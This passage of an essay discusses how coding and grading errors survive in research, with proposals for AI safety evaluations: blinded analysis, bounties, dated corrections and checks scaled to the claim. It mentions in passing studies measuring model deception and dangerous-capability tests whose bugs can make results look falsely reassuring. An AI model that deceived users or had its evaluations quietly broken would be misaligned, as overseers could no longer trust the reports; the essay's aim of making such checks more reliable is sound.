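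With these rates, the invented example is almost balanced, with about 9.2 of the ten expected-direction bugs surviving and 9.1 of the others. But the applicants had one sitting, and a researcher with a puzzling result may go back to the code for weeks. If each look had the same chance of success as in the experiment, independently of the others, three looks at a welcome result would catch 22% of the bugs and 17 looks at an unwelcome one would catch 81%, which is close to the invented rates. On this reading, most of the bias comes from people stopping their search sooner when the result is welcome, which the experiment did not measure.

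Two other findings are consistent with selective debugging, though both have other explanations. *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing* (2022) describes 18 coding errors in released versions of forensic DNA software. Someone found each error because an example had given an unexpected result. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, used a program to recalculate over 250,000 published *p*-values. One paper in eight contained an error that might have changed a conclusion, and such errors were more common among results reported as significant. Authors may have checked those results less carefully, but journals also prefer significant results, so an error that made a result significant may have made the paper easier to publish.

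### What safety researchers expect to find

A developer that tests its own model for dangerous abilities usually hopes to find none. Ferman and Finamor discuss a similar situation in economics, the placebo test, in which researchers look for an effect where there should be none. If a bug hides a real effect, the test appears to have worked and nobody investigates.

If a broken tool makes a developer's agent fail ordinary programming tasks, engineers will want to know why the model is doing worse than a competitor's. They have less reason to look for a bug when the same tool breaks during a test of hacking ability, because a low score there is reassuring. The bug may therefore go uncorrected for longest in the test where it matters most for safety.

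Researchers who are looking for danger have the opposite expectation. A team that sets out to show that models deceive their users will probably keep working on its prompts or code if it measures a deception rate of 0%, but it may accept a rate of 12% as a finding. Some of the extra work is legitimate, because a weak test can miss real deception. But if the 12% comes from a grader that mistakes confused answers for lies, the error is more likely to go uncorrected.

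These two biases would affect different claims, so they would not cancel out. Developers' reports would be too reassuring and outsiders' demonstrations too alarming, often about different models. Nobody seems to have measured either bias in safety research. The known cases include errors in both directions, and some teams do examine results that suit them. METR's correction, for example, lowered its most striking numbers.

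### After someone finds the error

An error can stay in the literature after someone finds it. In *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science*, Shepperd and Yousefi (2023) examined the 2,816 computer science papers that the Retraction Watch database listed as retracted by May 2022. The stated reasons included a problem with the analysis for only 1% of them, or about 28 papers in 20 years, compared with 3.1% in other fields. Fake peer review (20%) and randomly generated text (14%) were far more common reasons in computer science.

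Computer scientists seldom retract papers for mistakes in analysis, but they write so much code that they probably make more of these mistakes than the retraction count shows. Some cases may also be hidden among the 56% of computer science retractions that came with little or no explanation, compared with 26% in other fields. Shepperd and Yousefi suspect that mass retractions by conferences partly explain the missing detail. They did not count corrections, which may deal with many smaller errors.

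Shepperd and Yousefi looked closely at 120 of the retracted papers. For 22 of them, no publicly available version was clearly marked as retracted. The typical paper had three versions online and one had 18, so a reader could easily find a copy without a warning even when the publisher had added one. Starting the year after retraction, other papers cited these 120 a total of 672 times. Warning the citing authors helps little. They mention another study, in which researchers sent up to three emails about each of 88 papers that had relied on retracted work. After a year, notices had appeared for nine of the 88.

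Much AI safety research appears on preprint servers, company websites and forums, where usually no editor can require a correction. Authors can correct such work within hours, faster than a journal could, but they can also change the text without telling anyone or leave the error in place. Even an acknowledged error may stay in the data, as HAL's doubled costs did. When the fault is in a shared library, the fix usually appears in release notes, which people who ran experiments last year have little reason to read.

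Formal correction can be quick when authors want it. Retraction Watch describes psychologists in Germany and Scotland who retracted a 2018 paper three days after learning of a coding error that invalidated its results. But the researchers who reported the error in their metformin trial had to wait almost two years.

Scientific American's opinion article *When Scientists Don’t Correct Errors, Misinformation and Deadly Consequences Can Follow* describes the resistance outsiders can face when they question published work. Its authors asked a diabetes journal for the data behind a study that they believed had fatal statistical errors. The editor refused and wrote that it was time to end "this never-ending story". The article also misreports a correction itself. It states that restoring the five countries missing from Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet reversed their finding, although that omission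 explained only a small part of the difference between the original and corrected results.

### Code checks by journals

Some journals now run authors' code before publishing a paper. The American Economic Association has a data editor whose team does this for its journals. CODECHECK, a scheme open to any field, asks an independent person to run a paper's code and publishes a certificate recording which results they could reproduce.

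These checks make sure the files exist and work, which saves later reviewers a lot of trouble. They don't test whether the code is correct, and Brodeur and colleagues found coding errors in papers from journals that already required data and code. Ferman and Finamor plausibly suggest that authors may debug more thoroughly if they expect someone to look at their code, but their experiment didn't test this.

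Although a journal could not afford to repeat a large training run, it could rerun the grading and statistics from saved records, usually in a few hours on an ordinary computer. This would cover the stages where the errors in HAL and in Otterson's comparison arose.

### Paying people to find errors

Checking other people's work brings little credit. The University of Bern's *ERROR* project, which describes error detection as having "little to gain and much to lose" for both sides, pays people to find mistakes in published papers. Reviewers receive a basic fee and a bonus that grows with the severity of the errors they find. Authors must agree to the review and also receive money if their work proves reliable. The project began with psychology and has a budget of 250,000 Swiss francs for four years.

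Requiring consent limits ERROR, because authors who doubt their code can decline. The error rate among volunteers may therefore be lower than the rate in the field as a whole. But ERROR chooses papers for their importance, so it can direct reviewers to work that nobody would otherwise have checked. The psychologist Malte Elson, one of its founders, argues in Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors* that science can't rely on "coincidental discovery of errors".

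Bounties in computing have recently drawn more reports than people can check. In October 2026 Google paused payments for bugs found in open-source software because its staff could not keep up with automated reports, according to TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026). The computer scientist Donald Knuth, who for decades has paid readers $2.56 for each new mistake they find in certain books, stopped examining new reports in November. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #7* (2026) explains that readers using language models were sending reports faster than he could check them. Most of the recent reports Knuth sampled were about real mistakes that someone else had already found. A bounty for safety research would need money for confirming reports as well as for finding errors, and it would need a public list of known errors.

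### Dated corrections and raw records

A dated public correction takes almost no effort to publish. It should state what was wrong, which versions and numbers it affects, and whether the conclusion changes. If the old figures stay visible, readers of older papers can check whether those papers used them. However, a correction reaches only people who return to the page.

Raw records make errors easier to find and fix. MemRiskBench's developers could rescore their saved replies, whereas the researchers who found the error in the Chinchilla fit had to work from a published chart. Privacy, licensing and the risk of publishing dangerous material sometimes prevent full release, but a developer can still show the records to a trusted outsider.

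### Blinded analysis

Blinded analysis is meant to prevent selective debugging. Researchers hide the result from themselves until they have finished checking the code, so they can't stop checking just because the result looks right. In 1932 the physicist Frank Dunnington used blinding in a measurement of the electron. He asked a machinist to set an angle in the apparatus close to, but not exactly at, 340 degrees. Nobody could calculate the answer without the true angle, which Dunnington did not learn until the end.

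A safety team could hide its result from itself with a few lines of code. Suppose training has reduced a model's rate of deception by 12 percentage points, a change of −12. A colleague picks a secret number, say 23, and the program adds it to every result it prints, so the team sees +11. Someone then fixes a bug and the printed result becomes +15. The team can see that the fix made the training look 4 points worse, but it can't tell whether the result still shows the reduction in deception it wanted. It removes the secret number only after completing the checks it listed in advance.

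Blinding has drawbacks. A surprising result is often the first sign of a bug, and the secret number hides the surprise, so the team has to test the code on cases with known answers before it looks at the result. Klein and Roodman also warn that none of the techniques they describe works when people judge each event by eye. Safety researchers need to read transcripts, and a reader who sees 30 deceptive replies has a good idea of the result. Removing the models' names and shuffling the transcripts would at least hide which side of a comparison each transcript came from.

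Nobody knows how much blinding reduces bias. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015), a psychologist and a physicist who want more fields to adopt it, call its effectiveness a question for future research. They also think investigators may lack the motivation to use blinding, since it could make the results they want harder to get. A team that finds full blinding impractical can still promise to run the same checks whatever the result.

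### Checks matched to the claim

Nobody has tested a scheme for deciding how much checking a safety result needs, but simple arithmetic offers a starting point. The cost of preventing one false conclusion is

hours per check / (chance of a decisive bug × chance that the check finds it).

Suppose one study in ten has a bug that makes its conclusion false. A two-hour check that finds 20% of such bugs takes 2 / (0.1 × 0.2) = 100 hours per false conclusion prevented. A 40-hour review that finds half of them takes 800 hours. If a false forum post would lead three people to waste a week each, or about 120 hours in total, only the short check is worth doing. If a false published finding would occupy ten people for a month, or about 1,600 hours, both are worth doing. When a result helps to justify releasing a model, the possible harm goes far beyond researchers' lost time.

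The proposal in this table follows from that reasoning and from the errors described in earlier sections. Each level includes the checks above it.

| Claim | Before release | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory post | Read 20 random records from prompt to score, count missing and unreadable replies, run one case with a known answer, and say what nobody has checked | Put dated corrections at the top |
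| Published finding | Plant errors to test the checks, have someone outside the project review the code, and fix the list of checks before seeing the result | Release code, versions and raw records |
| Result used to justify deployment | Have another team write its own grader and analysis, and run the whole test on a model trained to misbehave | Give outside reviewers the full records, and repeat the checks when the code changes |

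Reading 20 randomly chosen records gives at least a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 14% or more of the dataset, if the reader recognises it. That is enough checking for a post that asks others to investigate, but far too little for a claim that a model never does something dangerous, because a fault in 1% of the records would probably be missed.

At the highest level, it also matters who decides that the checking is finished. Klein and Roodman note that large physics collaborations can let a wider group than the analysts decide to reveal a result. A developer could similarly let people who aren't responsible for the release date decide when the checking is finished.

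### The objection that checking is too slow

Safety researchers often have little time. A company may replace a model within months, so a study delayed three months by verification may give a correct answer about a system that few people still use. Small teams also have to choose between checking an old result and getting a new one. Physicists have similarly complained that blinding slows their work. Klein and Roodman accept some delay as worthwhile, replying that in the examples they review, blinding slowed work only to the extent that people checked it more carefully before looking at the answer.

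The objection is strongest for exploratory work, where a rough result can help others decide what to study and further research may soon expose a mistake. It also applies to warnings. A team that sees signs of an immediate danger should report them at once, label the result as unchecked and keep checking. The objection is much weaker for a claim that a model is safe to release, because the developer sets the release date and can delay it until the checks are done.

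The delay may also be shorter than people fear. Redwood Research estimated that a process to catch exposed chains of thought would take a couple of person-weeks. Software is also making some checks cheaper. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how well AI systems find errors in economics papers that evaluate policies. Early reasoning models found about 30% of the errors, and by July 2026 the best system found 99% when a paper contained a single error. The price of finding half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year. The systems did worse on papers with several errors, and their stated confidence was too unreliable to show when a person could skip the review. A team can run such a system overnight, but someone still has to read its report before the team publishes the result.
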